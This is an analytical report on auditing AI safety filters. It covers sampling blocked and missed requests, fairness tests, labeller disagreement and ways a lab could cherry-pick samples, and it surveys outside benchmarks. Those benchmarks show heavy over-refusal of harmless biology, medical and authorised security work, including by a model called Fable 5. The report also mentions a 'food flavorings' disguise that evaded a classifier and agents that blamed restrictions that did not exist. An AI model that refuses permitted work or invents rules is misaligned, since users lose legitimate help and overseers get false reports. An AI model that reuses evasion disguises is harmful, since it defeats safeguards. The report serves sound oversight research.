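In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI companies could report how often harmful interactions occur because this "only requires analyzing a small sample". They are right about common problems but wrong about very rare ones. If a chatbot gets 5% of medical questions wrong, 1,000 graded answers would put the rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. But estimating a rate *p* to within a fifth of its value takes about 96/*p* labels. According to Wei and colleagues, a rate of 10% requires 865 labels and a rate of 0.1% requires about 96,000. A rate of one in 200,000 requires about 19 million, or almost two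 full days of the hypothetical traffic.

Wei and colleagues had the opposite problem when measuring how well Reddit moderators remove personal attacks. They could download the visible comments, but the records of removed comments were incomplete. They had to assume that every removal was correct, so they could only give upper limits on the share of attacks removed. These limits ranged from about 10% in the politics forum to 84% in the legal advice forum. Outsiders who study an AI filter usually can't see either the allowed or the blocked requests.

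### Sampling where misses are likely

Reviewers can reduce the work by looking mainly at requests that are more likely to be misses. Most classifiers give each request a score, and a harmful request that got through may well have a score just under the threshold. Reviewers can draw more heavily from high-scoring requests and then correct for having done so:

estimated misses = sum of 1/π*ᵢ* over the misses found

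Here π*ᵢ* is the probability that request *i* entered the sample. A sampled miss that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 misses, and a miss that had a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average as long as every request has some chance of selection and the reviewers label correctly.

Pinterest does this every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). When the company used risk scores as well as views to choose its samples, the share of violations in them was 6 to 11 times as large for the same number of labels. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses the same correction to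 count rare false positives.

The method is poor at estimating rare misses among requests with lower scores, which matters a lot for safety filters. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses in the hypothetical day are among the 1% of allowed requests with the highest scores. If reviewers read 10,000 of those roughly 100,000 requests, they will find about four misses, each counting as ten, for a rough but usable estimate of 40. If they also read 10,000 of the remaining 9.86 million requests, they will find none of the other ten misses about 99% of the time. By the rule of three, there could still be almost 3,000 misses among those requests. If they do find one, it will count as nearly a thousand and make the estimate far too high.

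Score-based sampling therefore works well for near misses but badly for harmful requests that the classifier didn't recognise at all, which include many coverage gaps. The "food flavorings" disguise, for instance, worked because the classifier gave the answer a low score. Taking the scores from a different model or sampling more heavily from accounts that the lab later banned would help, but making the sample depend more strongly on the same scores would not. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the scores to the fourth power made the range of uncertainty 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged.

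An AI system could also read far more requests than people could. Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day, so labelling 600,000 requests would be feasible. In the hypothetical, these would contain about three misses. A labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand would also produce about 600 false alarms, but experts could read them in a few days. The experts still wouldn't find misses that the AI labeller failed to recognise. The public couldn't use this approach because it requires access to hundreds of thousands of private conversations, but a lab or a vetted auditor could.

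### Why differences between groups are hard to interpret

Suppose 2% of a filter's English blocks are correct, but only 0.5% of its Swahili blocks are. This looks like bias against Swahili speakers, since the filter seems to block them on weaker grounds. Economists call this reasoning the outcome test. Gary Becker proposed it for lending. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally safe minority applicants. Researchers apply the same test to police searches by comparing how often searches of each group find contraband. The equivalent measure for a filter is precision, the share of its blocks that are correct.

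However, precision can differ between groups that the filter treats the same. In this hypothetical comparison, each group sends a million requests and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 19 | 190 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Precision | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
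| False positive rate | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Groups A and B have the same false positive rate, but precision is about five times as high for A because A sends more harmful requests. Groups A and C have the same precision, but the filter blocks twice as large a share of C's harmless requests. Someone who saw only a sample of blocks would suspect bias against B and overlook C's higher false positive rate. To calculate these rates, they would need to know how many requests each group sent.

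The general difficulty is called infra-marginality. A hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, including the obvious cases, so it doesn't reveal where the threshold is. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, although they apply the same standard to both.

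The test can even indicate discrimination against the wrong group. In another of their examples, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. These figures fit equally well whether police search red drivers at a lower level of suspicion than blue drivers (30% against 35%) or at a higher one (30% against 25%). Simoiu and colleagues developed a statistical model that estimates these thresholds directly, applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that the ordinary outcome test could mislead in practice. The problem has led to several other attempts at a better test, including *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

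Filters are easier to test than police officers in this respect because the lab knows the threshold. If it published the score and threshold for each blocked request, outsiders could limit the comparison to requests just above the threshold. If those requests were harmful less often in Swahili than in English, the classifier would be overestimating the risk of Swahili requests. This method would largely avoid infra-marginality, but it would require a very large sample because so few blocked requests are harmful.

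Equal false positive rates don't prove fairness either. Chemists ask more borderline questions about chemistry than poets do, so even a well-designed filter will wrongly block more of their requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) dealt with a similar problem when they tested 21 models for *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Prompts about some groups were more often toxic, which raised the refusal rates for those groups, so Al Hasan and Biswas calculated what each rate would have been if every group had the same mix of toxic and benign prompts. An auditor could adjust for subject in the same way if the lab released counts by subject.

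Usually nobody knows which group a user belongs to. A prompt shows its language and sometimes hints at a dialect, but it rarely reveals the writer's race, religion or disability. Software can guess dialect from the text, but its errors could create a false difference in block rates or hide a real one. Al Hasan and Biswas sorted prompts by the group they mention, not by who wrote them. That test is useful, but a filter could treat questions about Muslims fairly and still block questions from Muslims too often, or the reverse.

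A random sample may also include too few requests in some languages. If 2% of blocked requests are in Swahili, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and probably none of those will be harmful. A lab that wanted outsiders to check for language bias would have to draw a separate sample for each language.

### Who decides what was harmful

The filter stops a blocked request before anything can happen, so there is no outcome to check, as there is with a police search that either finds contraband or doesn't. Someone has to judge whether the request was harmful, and even specialists often disagree about dual-use requests.

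The most relevant measurement comes from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026). Three security experts rated 430 requests for a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that a software vulnerability can be triggered. They rated how far a correct answer would bring someone towards a working attack, using a four-level scale. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time, and the ratings scored 0.615 on a common measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers reduced the scale to "safe" and "risky", pairs agreed 82.4% of the time.

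Agreement is no better for more general kinds of harm. Three annotators labelled each of 1,725 exchanges for *WildGuard* (2024). On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether the response was, and 0.72 on whether the model had refused, which is closer to a question of fact. In 30% of conversations in part of the *DICES Dataset* (2023), an in-house safety expert judged the conversation unsafe while a crowd of ordinary raters judged it safe. The reverse happened in 4%. A lab could therefore make its filter look much more precise by using its own experts as labellers instead of the public.

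These disagreements are large compared with the numbers that the sample is supposed to measure. Suppose reviewers mislabel 5% of items in each direction. In the hypothetical sample of 1,000 blocks, they would correctly label 22 of the 23 harmful requests, but would also label 49 harmless ones as harmful. They would report a precision of 7.1% instead of 2.3%. If the reviewers' error rates are known, there is a standard correction:

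true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of harmless items that reviewers label harmful, and *r* is the share of harmful items that they label harmful. With *f* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.95, the formula turns 7.1% back into 2.3%. But the formula only works if there is a right answer to check the reviewers' labels against.

The same errors lower the estimated false positive rate only from 0.40% to 0.38%, which is a good reason to rely on it more than on precision.

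There may be no single right answer about whether some requests are harmful. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' safety ratings in mental health and concluded that their disagreements reflected different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't resolve. To show such disagreement, an auditor could report a range instead of a single number, from the share of blocked requests that every reviewer called harmful to the share that at least one did.

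This problem tends not to show up in benchmarks because their designers leave out disputed cases. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 biology prompts in *BioTIER* (2026), which includes only prompts on which reviewers reached consensus. This is sensible for a test with an answer key. A random sample of blocks, without this selection, would probably contain many disputed cases, since a filter with a wide safety margin blocks many borderline requests. The sample might also contain many obvious mistakes, so the 82.4% agreement in CyberDualEval may not apply to it.

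AI labellers don't remove the difficulty. The two AI judges that Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed closely on over-refusal but poorly on harmful answers. One judge's labels gave a model a harmful-answer rate of 0.11%, while the other's gave 1.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if software could detect harm perfectly, companies would use it to prevent the harm and have nothing left to report.

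### Missing context and the lab's own rules

Reviewers also need the full input the filter received. They can't judge a request to "finish the script" without the script. A harmful question split across the functions of a program looks like ordinary code unless the reviewer has the whole file. In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) warns that a filter can miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file, yet block a harmless task because of its keywords. If a lab removed the attachments from a published sample, some attacks would look harmless.

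Even the full conversation rarely shows who sent a request or whether a penetration test was authorised. Pinterest's labellers see the content and some metadata but not the user's identity. That is enough to decide whether a picture breaks the rules, but often not enough to judge a dual-use request.

Precision also depends on whether reviewers count blocks in the safety margin as mistakes. Suppose 30,000 of the 39,996 harmless blocks in the hypothetical were in the margin. The filter's precision would be (950 + 30,000) / 40,946, or about 76%, if reviewers judged blocks by the lab's policy, but still 2.3% if they judged them by whether the requests were harmful.

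Existing datasets can't settle which standard is right, because their labels reflect their own policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited WildGuard's labels and found that some flipped under another organisation's rules, partly because the two policies set different limits for dual-use cases. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that the acceptable level of dual-use risk is a matter of values, and that a chatbot open to everyone should not have to meet the same standard as a service for verified biologists.

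A useful sample would label each blocked request twice, once for whether it violated the lab's policy and once for whether it was harmful. If few of the requests violated the policy, the classifier is making mistakes, which the lab can fix by retraining it. If most violated the policy but few were harmful, the classifier works but the policy is too broad, and more training won't help.

### How a lab could choose a flattering sample

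These calculations assume that the lab draws its sample at random. A lab that picks its own examples could get almost any result it wanted. From the 40,946 blocks in the hypothetical, it could choose 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, and the filter would appear to have a precision of 10%. It could also leave out the most embarrassing mistakes.

If a lab chose its sample to mislead, outsiders probably couldn't tell by examining it. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes a method for choosing records that make an unfair system look fair. The method picks as many records of each kind as it needs to remove the visible bias, while keeping the sample as similar as possible to the full data. It was tested on criminal risk scores from Florida, which rated black defendants as higher risk than white defendants. From 4,000 records, the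 method selected 2,000 in which the racial gap was much smaller. With suitable settings, these looked as natural as an honest random sample when compared with a separate set of real records. People checking a sample of blocked requests would usually have nothing to compare it with, so they would find the bias even harder to detect.

Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that society needs other ways to certify such results. For blocked requests, one way would be a random draw that the lab commits to in advance:

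1. The lab announces the dates, the sample size, what counts as a block and how it will handle exceptions.
2. At the end of the period, it publishes the number of blocks and a cryptographic fingerprint of its log. This is a short code that doesn't reveal the records but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
3. A public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw, then produces a number that nobody could have predicted.
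4. A published program uses that number to select the records, and whoever examines them checks that they match the fingerprint.

The order matters because a lab that knew the random number before it fixed the log could arrange the records so that the program selected flattering ones. If the lab could repeat the draw in private, it could keep the best result. In the hypothetical, the best of 20 draws would typically show a precision of about 3.2% instead of 2.3%. Announcing the dates beforehand stops the lab from picking its best week afterwards, but it could still loosen the filter during the audit. Someone other than the lab could prevent that by choosing the dates at random after they have passed.

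The fingerprint doesn't prove that the log was complete in the first place. Most users are told when a filter blocks their request, so if each notice included a record number, they could check that their block was in the log. If a lab left out 10% of its blocks at random and 30 blocked users each checked for one block, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one would find a record missing.

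The hardest exceptions are requests too dangerous to publish. In the hypothetical sample, these would mostly be among the 23 harmful ones. If the lab quietly removed all 23, every block in the remaining 977 would look like a mistake. If it replaced them with other records, the sample would no longer be random. The lab should instead keep each withheld record's place in the sample and publish only its category and label there, and someone independent should check that the label is correct.

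## What outside tests already show about over-refusal, bias and gaps

Outsiders can learn a lot about safety filters without data from the labs. In the summer of 2026, independent testers found that Claude Fable 5 blocked high-school biology questions, medical exam questions and almost every request to diagnose a rare disease. But they couldn't measure how often real users ran into these blocks, and they usually couldn't tell whether a filter had blocked a request or the model had refused it.

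### How the tests work

Testers usually write harmless prompts that look dangerous, send them to a model and count the refusals. XSTest was the first benchmark of this kind, according to the history in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). It contains 250 safe prompts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (a question about stopping a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts, tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts. FalseReject (2025) added about 16,000 prompts with suitable answers, so developers could train models to refuse less.

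A tester who counted only refusals of harmless prompts would give the best score to a model that answers everything. In their May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas therefore sent harmful prompts too. Anyone can download and run these models, so no company's filter came between the testers and the model. Four of the models had these rates on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got a harmful answer |
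|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of giving harmful answers. Airavata refused a large share of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while the Qwen model did well on both. So safety doesn't always require over-refusal. This doesn't prove that a lab like Anthropic could narrow its safety margin without added risk, though, because the audit didn't include the tailored jailbreaks that the margin protects against.

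The choice of benchmark also matters a lot. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest.

### What a filter adds to a model's own refusals

Few outside studies separate the filter from the model. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, did so by comparing a small Qwen model with and without an external filter. The filter, Jev, estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful. They used 970 prompts and tried two ways of applying it:

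| Setup | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 527 | 3 |
| Filter blocks every prompt scoring 0.5 or more | 17 | 27 |
| Filter blocks prompts scoring 0.9 or more, and checks answers to those between 0.3 and 0.9 | 40 | 10 |

The filter made the system much safer but also raised refusals of safe prompts ninefold. Of the 27 refusals in the second setup, 24 came from the filter, which blocked "What is suicide?" and a question about choking an opponent in judo. In the third setup, the filter blocked 13 answers after the model had written them. One of the researchers read all 13 and judged six harmless. The filter had scored these answers without seeing the questions, a weakness it shares with Anthropic's first output classifier.

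Every safe prompt in XSTest was chosen because it resembles a dangerous one, so the refusal rate of 10.8% (27 of 250) doesn't mean that the filter would block a tenth of ordinary requests.

Outsiders can only run this kind of comparison on filters that companies offer separately. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers several of them, including OpenAI's moderation service. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, some of whose filters were included. Of the 7,232 prompts, 5,083 were messages that real people had sent to a public chatbot. Only about 7% of these messages were toxic, so they are closer to ordinary traffic than XSTest is. Some filters caught more harmful prompts than others but also blocked more harmless ones. These results don't apply to the filters around Fable 5, which outsiders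 can test only through the finished product.

### What testers found with Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its June release, with fallbacks switched on. The safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index to Claude Opus 4.8, compared with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions. Most of these tasks were science questions. In a separate benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on only 2% of tasks.

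Other testers found much higher rates. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran eight medical benchmarks. A pseudonymous tester published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which covers 120 academic questions. The overview *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected results from several testing organisations.

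| Test | Share that Fable 5 blocked or passed to another model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| PubMedQA (questions on medical abstracts) | 20.0% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks for AI agents) | about 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
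| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 99.4% | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 questions | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |

The figure for Agents' Last Exam suggests that the earlier estimate of 15%, based on its pass rates, was too low.

An overall score can hide frequent refusals in one subject. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the set.

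The medical results come from questions with a plain educational or clinical purpose. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on each of the four text benchmarks. Difficulty does not explain most of Fable 5's MedQA refusals, since the other three models all answered 215 of the 258 questions it failed or refused. About 92% of the refused questions came from the exam's first stage, which covers basic science such as physiology and pharmacology. This pattern fits a filter that reacts to biology as a subject.

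Changing the prompt's wording made little difference. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the statement that Fable 5 was assisting a specialist physician from the original RareBench prompt and resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases. Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again.

The researchers couldn't determine whether Anthropic's classifier caused the refusals, partly because no refused question had gone to Opus 4.8. But developers have to switch fallbacks on, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the classifier wasn't involved. The researchers also thought exam questions fell well outside the classifier's stated scope, but Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, so the filter probably worked as the company intended.

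The pseudonymous test supports this explanation. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The tester emphasized that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology (15 of 15 questions against 11 of 15), but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

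Fable 5 also answered all 15 questions on computer security, although other testers reported many refusals on security work. The questions tested textbook knowledge, and the filter may react mainly to practical tasks.

Refusals continued with Fable 5.1 in September. On launch day the biology software company LatchBio reported results from 10,552 runs. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks in one drug-development benchmark and none of the long ones. It readily wrote statistical code and analysed data from mice and zebrafish, but often refused to interpret human genomes. On tasks outside biosecurity, it usually stopped partway through, typically after running four commands. This suggests that something in the data set off the filter, and a test of short questions would have missed it.

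Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports frequent refusals on biology and security tasks. Fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Counting those as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index. Its earlier figure of 8% for Fable 5 counted tasks instead of tokens, so the lower number doesn't show an improvement.

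### Biology and security tests of other models

Other models refused harmless biology before Fable 5 did. In May 2026 Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version. One task was to design a protein that binds tightly to a target, which was a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Only the target changed, so a difference in refusals should reflect how risky the system rated the target.

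| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Outside testers found, without any help from Anthropic, that refusals of benign tasks more than doubled from one version of Claude Opus to the next, Opus 4.7. The earlier version already refused every dual-use task, so Opus 4.7 couldn't refuse more of them. Opus 4.7 may have resisted jailbreaks better, which the benchmark didn't test, but it was clearly less useful to researchers with harmless projects.

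In the same study, Weidener and colleagues also found gaps when they tested models with 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful. They sent each prompt five times. The Claude models refused all 75 attempts, while Mistral Large 3 refused one. The researchers kept the text of the prompts private.

However, the researchers could not separate the effects of filters from those of the models. Almost all of the Claude refusals (99.8%) gave the same kind of reason, which suggests an automatic policy, but they could only attribute the result to Anthropic's service as a whole.

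The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives very different results for another biology benchmark, BioTIER, where 13 models answered between 97.2% and 100% of the 144 harmless questions. The two studies used different sets of models, which may explain part of the difference. The prompts differed too, as BioTIER's harmless set consists of scientific questions, while Weidener and colleagues asked for design work. Neither study shows how often biologists get refused, because that depends on how much of their work resembles each test.

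Even models from one company can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on 844 biological sequences, some of them toxins. Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, but also none of the toxins.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. These prompts are closer to real use than benchmark prompts because the students wrote them under pressure during the competition, and every request was authorised. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack. These figures include vague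 advice as a refusal, so the share of outright refusals was lower.

The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, since a refused prompt sometimes works on a second attempt. Still, it is plausible that models treat the claim as a warning sign, because they can't check it and attackers make it too.

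### Evidence of bias

The best evidence is about prompts that mention particular groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond when someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Two AI judges agreed closely on which responses were refusals, so the differences in refusal rates are probably real.

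The audit also reports that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but this is less certain. In the most striking case, Airavata gave harmful answers to 9.0% of prompts about people with mental disabilities, but it did badly in general. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates the audit quotes range from 0.04% for prompts about Muslims to 0.20% for prompts about women. The judges' estimates of this model's overall rate differed tenfold, more than the gap between the groups.

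Pan and Xu, cited by Weidener and colleagues, found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive Chinese-language prompts much more often than models from elsewhere. Al Hasan and Biswas noticed that many wrongly refused prompts concerned persuasion or political disagreement. One was a request for help with a website for debating free speech.

All four benchmarks in their audit are in English, so the results can't show whether a model refuses the same question more often in Swahili than in English. They also don't show whether it treats a writer's dialect as a sign of danger. And because the models ran without external filters, the audit measured refusals but not blocks.

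Fable 5's refusals differ most clearly between groups of patients. In the second RareBench run, it refused 99.7% of 624 cases from a collection consisting mainly of inherited metabolic diseases of childhood, which would have made it nearly useless to a paediatrician for this task. It refused 48.8% of 82 cases from another collection, and the cases it answered there were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these rates to their first prompt, but the counts match the second run.) It is hard to see how diagnosing a child's metabolic disease would help an attacker more than diagnosing an adult's lupus.

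### What users' complaints show

The public already has one sample of real blocked requests, because users post them. Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the day after Fable 5's release. An immunologist said the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, and another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a security job. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly every session on his account fell back to Opus 4.8, including one where he had typed only "hello!".

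These reports are valuable because no benchmark designer would have thought to test "hello!". They also had some effect, as Anthropic acknowledged within days that the safeguards were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. Anthropic had expected complaints, and its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, had told Fortune at launch that the company was working on improvements.

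Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes an outcry over the hidden safeguard on AI development, with AI researchers among the loudest critics. The outcry is evidence about that policy, not about how often the filters made mistakes.

The posts are a badly skewed sample. They over-represent absurd blocks, and someone who asked about their own illness or pasted in an employer's code probably won't post about it. Users with large audiences also get noticed more. Readers see only what the poster chose to show, so they can't check whether a stored memory or an attached file caused the block.

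The number of complaints is also weak evidence of how often filters block harmless requests. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. If one in a thousand had a request absurdly blocked, that would be 18,000 to 30,000 people, enough to produce many screenshots on social media even if the filter worked well for everyone else.

### Where outside tests fall short

Public benchmarks lose value over time because developers can train on them. A model may learn to answer XSTest's 250 safe prompts without getting better at similar questions. Testers can avoid this by keeping their prompts secret, but they still have to send them to the lab to run the test. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning in AI, refused to expose its private questions on those terms and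 didn't run its verified evaluation.

Refusals are also hard to count accurately. Many studies search for phrases such as "I can't help" or ask another AI system to judge. The unfiltered model in the Jev study was recorded as refusing three safe prompts, but it had answered one of them, about pineapples joining political parties. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also checked by hand 40 answers that had been classed as harmful and found that six were safe.

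A refusal may not be about safety. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave AI agents tools that silently returned empty or broken data. In 1 of 396 cases, the agent blamed a rule or restriction that didn't exist. After Singh added a sentence about privacy and security to the instructions, this happened in 15 of 380 cases. An auditor who counted these cases as over-refusal would be mistaking tool failures for excessive caution.

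Fallbacks are easy to overlook. Anthropic's coding tool recorded them in a separate log, so testers had to search for them. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, now records fallbacks.

The software around the model can also change the result. On one benchmark, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when one program passed it the tasks and 16.8% when another did. With Opus 5, the second program had generally caused more refusals than the first. Users with different software may therefore see a very different refusal rate from the published one.

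Testers also risk losing their accounts unless the lab has agreed to protect them, because someone who sends thousands of dangerous-looking prompts behaves much like an attacker. Even without a ban, testing may distort the results, since Anthropic can apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules.

Finally, labs can change a filter at any time without changing the model's name. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 refused 44% of lists of forty digits as cybersecurity risks when spaces separated the digits, but none when the same digits had no spaces. When the researchers repeated some of their tests in November, they saw no refusals. Anthropic may have fixed the fault, but outsiders can't tell when or how, or whether the change had other effects.

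### What real samples would add

Outside tests show how likely a filter is to block a certain kind of request. To work out how many users this affects, outsiders also need to know how common such requests are. Suppose a filter blocks every high-school biology question and about half of all medical questions, roughly as in the pseudonymous test. If biology homework makes up 0.2% of traffic and medical questions 1%, these blocks affect about 0.7% of requests. If the shares are 2% and 6%, they affect about 5%. The test results would be the same in both cases, but a random sample of blocked requests, published with the totals, would show the actual share.

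Real samples would also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. The researchers who discovered the problem with spaced digits were studying watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in a model's output. They found it only because their experiment needed lists of digits. Other users have probably run into equally strange faults that no researcher has seen.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not determine which safeguard had refused the medical questions or why. Outsiders could do so if each record included the filter's category and score.

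Samples of blocked requests would improve outside tests. After a lab announced an update, outsiders could resend the harmless requests from an earlier sample and count how many the filter still blocked. They could also translate a blocked question into other languages, or change the group it mentions, and see whether the filter still blocks it. The samples wouldn't replace outside tests, which are much better at finding harmful requests that get through.

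## What platforms and web filters learned from publishing their decisions

Social media platforms publish more than a billion records of their moderation decisions a year, but the records leave out the posts, so outsiders can't use them to tell how many decisions were wrong. Archives that did include the blocked material, such as copyright takedown notices and leaked lists of banned websites, revealed many more mistakes. However, most of that material was already public, unlike people's prompts to a chatbot.

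### Proposals to copy platform reports

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that AI companies publish transparency reports like those of social media platforms. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the harm, report how often users encountered it, and analyse how well its safety filters prevent it. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposed a standard format based on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each company would report how often users break its usage policy, how accurately it detects violations, and whether users can appeal.

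Under both proposals, companies would label random samples of what users do and publish the resulting rates, but they wouldn't have to publish the samples themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor list only harms from things a chatbot says or helps someone do, not the blocking of harmless questions, so a lab could follow most of their proposal without revealing anything about over-refusal.

Platforms chose to publish totals partly because case details could compromise users' privacy, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Google published the first such report in 2010, and 88 technology companies had done so by 2021, but new voluntary reporting from the major platforms has since fallen steeply. The companies choose what to count and how, and they rarely give outsiders enough access to check the results.

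Counts alone can still be revealing. X's first report under EU rules showed that Dutch, Italian and Polish were each the main language of at most two moderators, compared with over 2,000 for English. An AI lab could publish a similar count of the people who check its filters in each language, without releasing any prompts.

### Removals, appeals and prevalence

A typical platform report gives the number of posts removed under each rule, the number of appeals and the number of posts restored. Meta and YouTube also estimate how much harmful material their moderation misses. Meta calls this measure prevalence:

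prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules / all views

To estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules, Meta has reviewers label the content seen in a random sample of views. A post with a million views is therefore far more likely to enter the sample than a post with ten. In late 2020, Meta reported that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views on Facebook. YouTube's equivalent figure, which covered all violations, was 16 to 18 per 10,000.

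Prevalence measures false negatives, which a sample of blocked requests leaves out. Platforms can measure it because violations are fairly common, but misses as rare as those in the hypothetical day of AI traffic would take millions of labels to measure. So AI labs could probably estimate the prevalence of sexual content or bad medical advice this way, but not of help with biological weapons.

Meta hired the accounting firm EY to audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly and that its internal controls worked. The audit is good evidence that Meta didn't invent the numbers. But EY judged the figures against Meta's own criteria, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would have labelled the same posts as hate speech.

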